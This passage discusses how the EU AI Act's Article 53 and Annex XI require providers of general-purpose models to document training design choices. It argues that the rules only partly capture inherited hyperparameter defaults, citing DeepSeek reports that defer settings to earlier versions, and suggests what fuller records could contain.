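The European Union's AI Act already requires some of the necessary records. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the methods for selecting and filtering data and the design of the training process, with "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Providers of models released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

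The requirement covers inherited defaults only in part. The annex does not define which choices are "key", so a provider could explain the number of layers and leave out the weight decay. It also does not expressly require an experiment for each choice, so "We kept the setting from our previous model" could arguably count as a rationale. Providers give the documents to the authorities on request, not to the public, so other developers would not learn from them.

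The reason for a setting is easily lost in current reports. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* builds on the optimiser configuration of V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* says that details it does not specify follow V3. A reader may need three reports to find one value, and the last may give no reason for it. A provider could make the record more useful by stating where each inherited setting came from, who last tested it and at what model size, and which safety methods depend on it.
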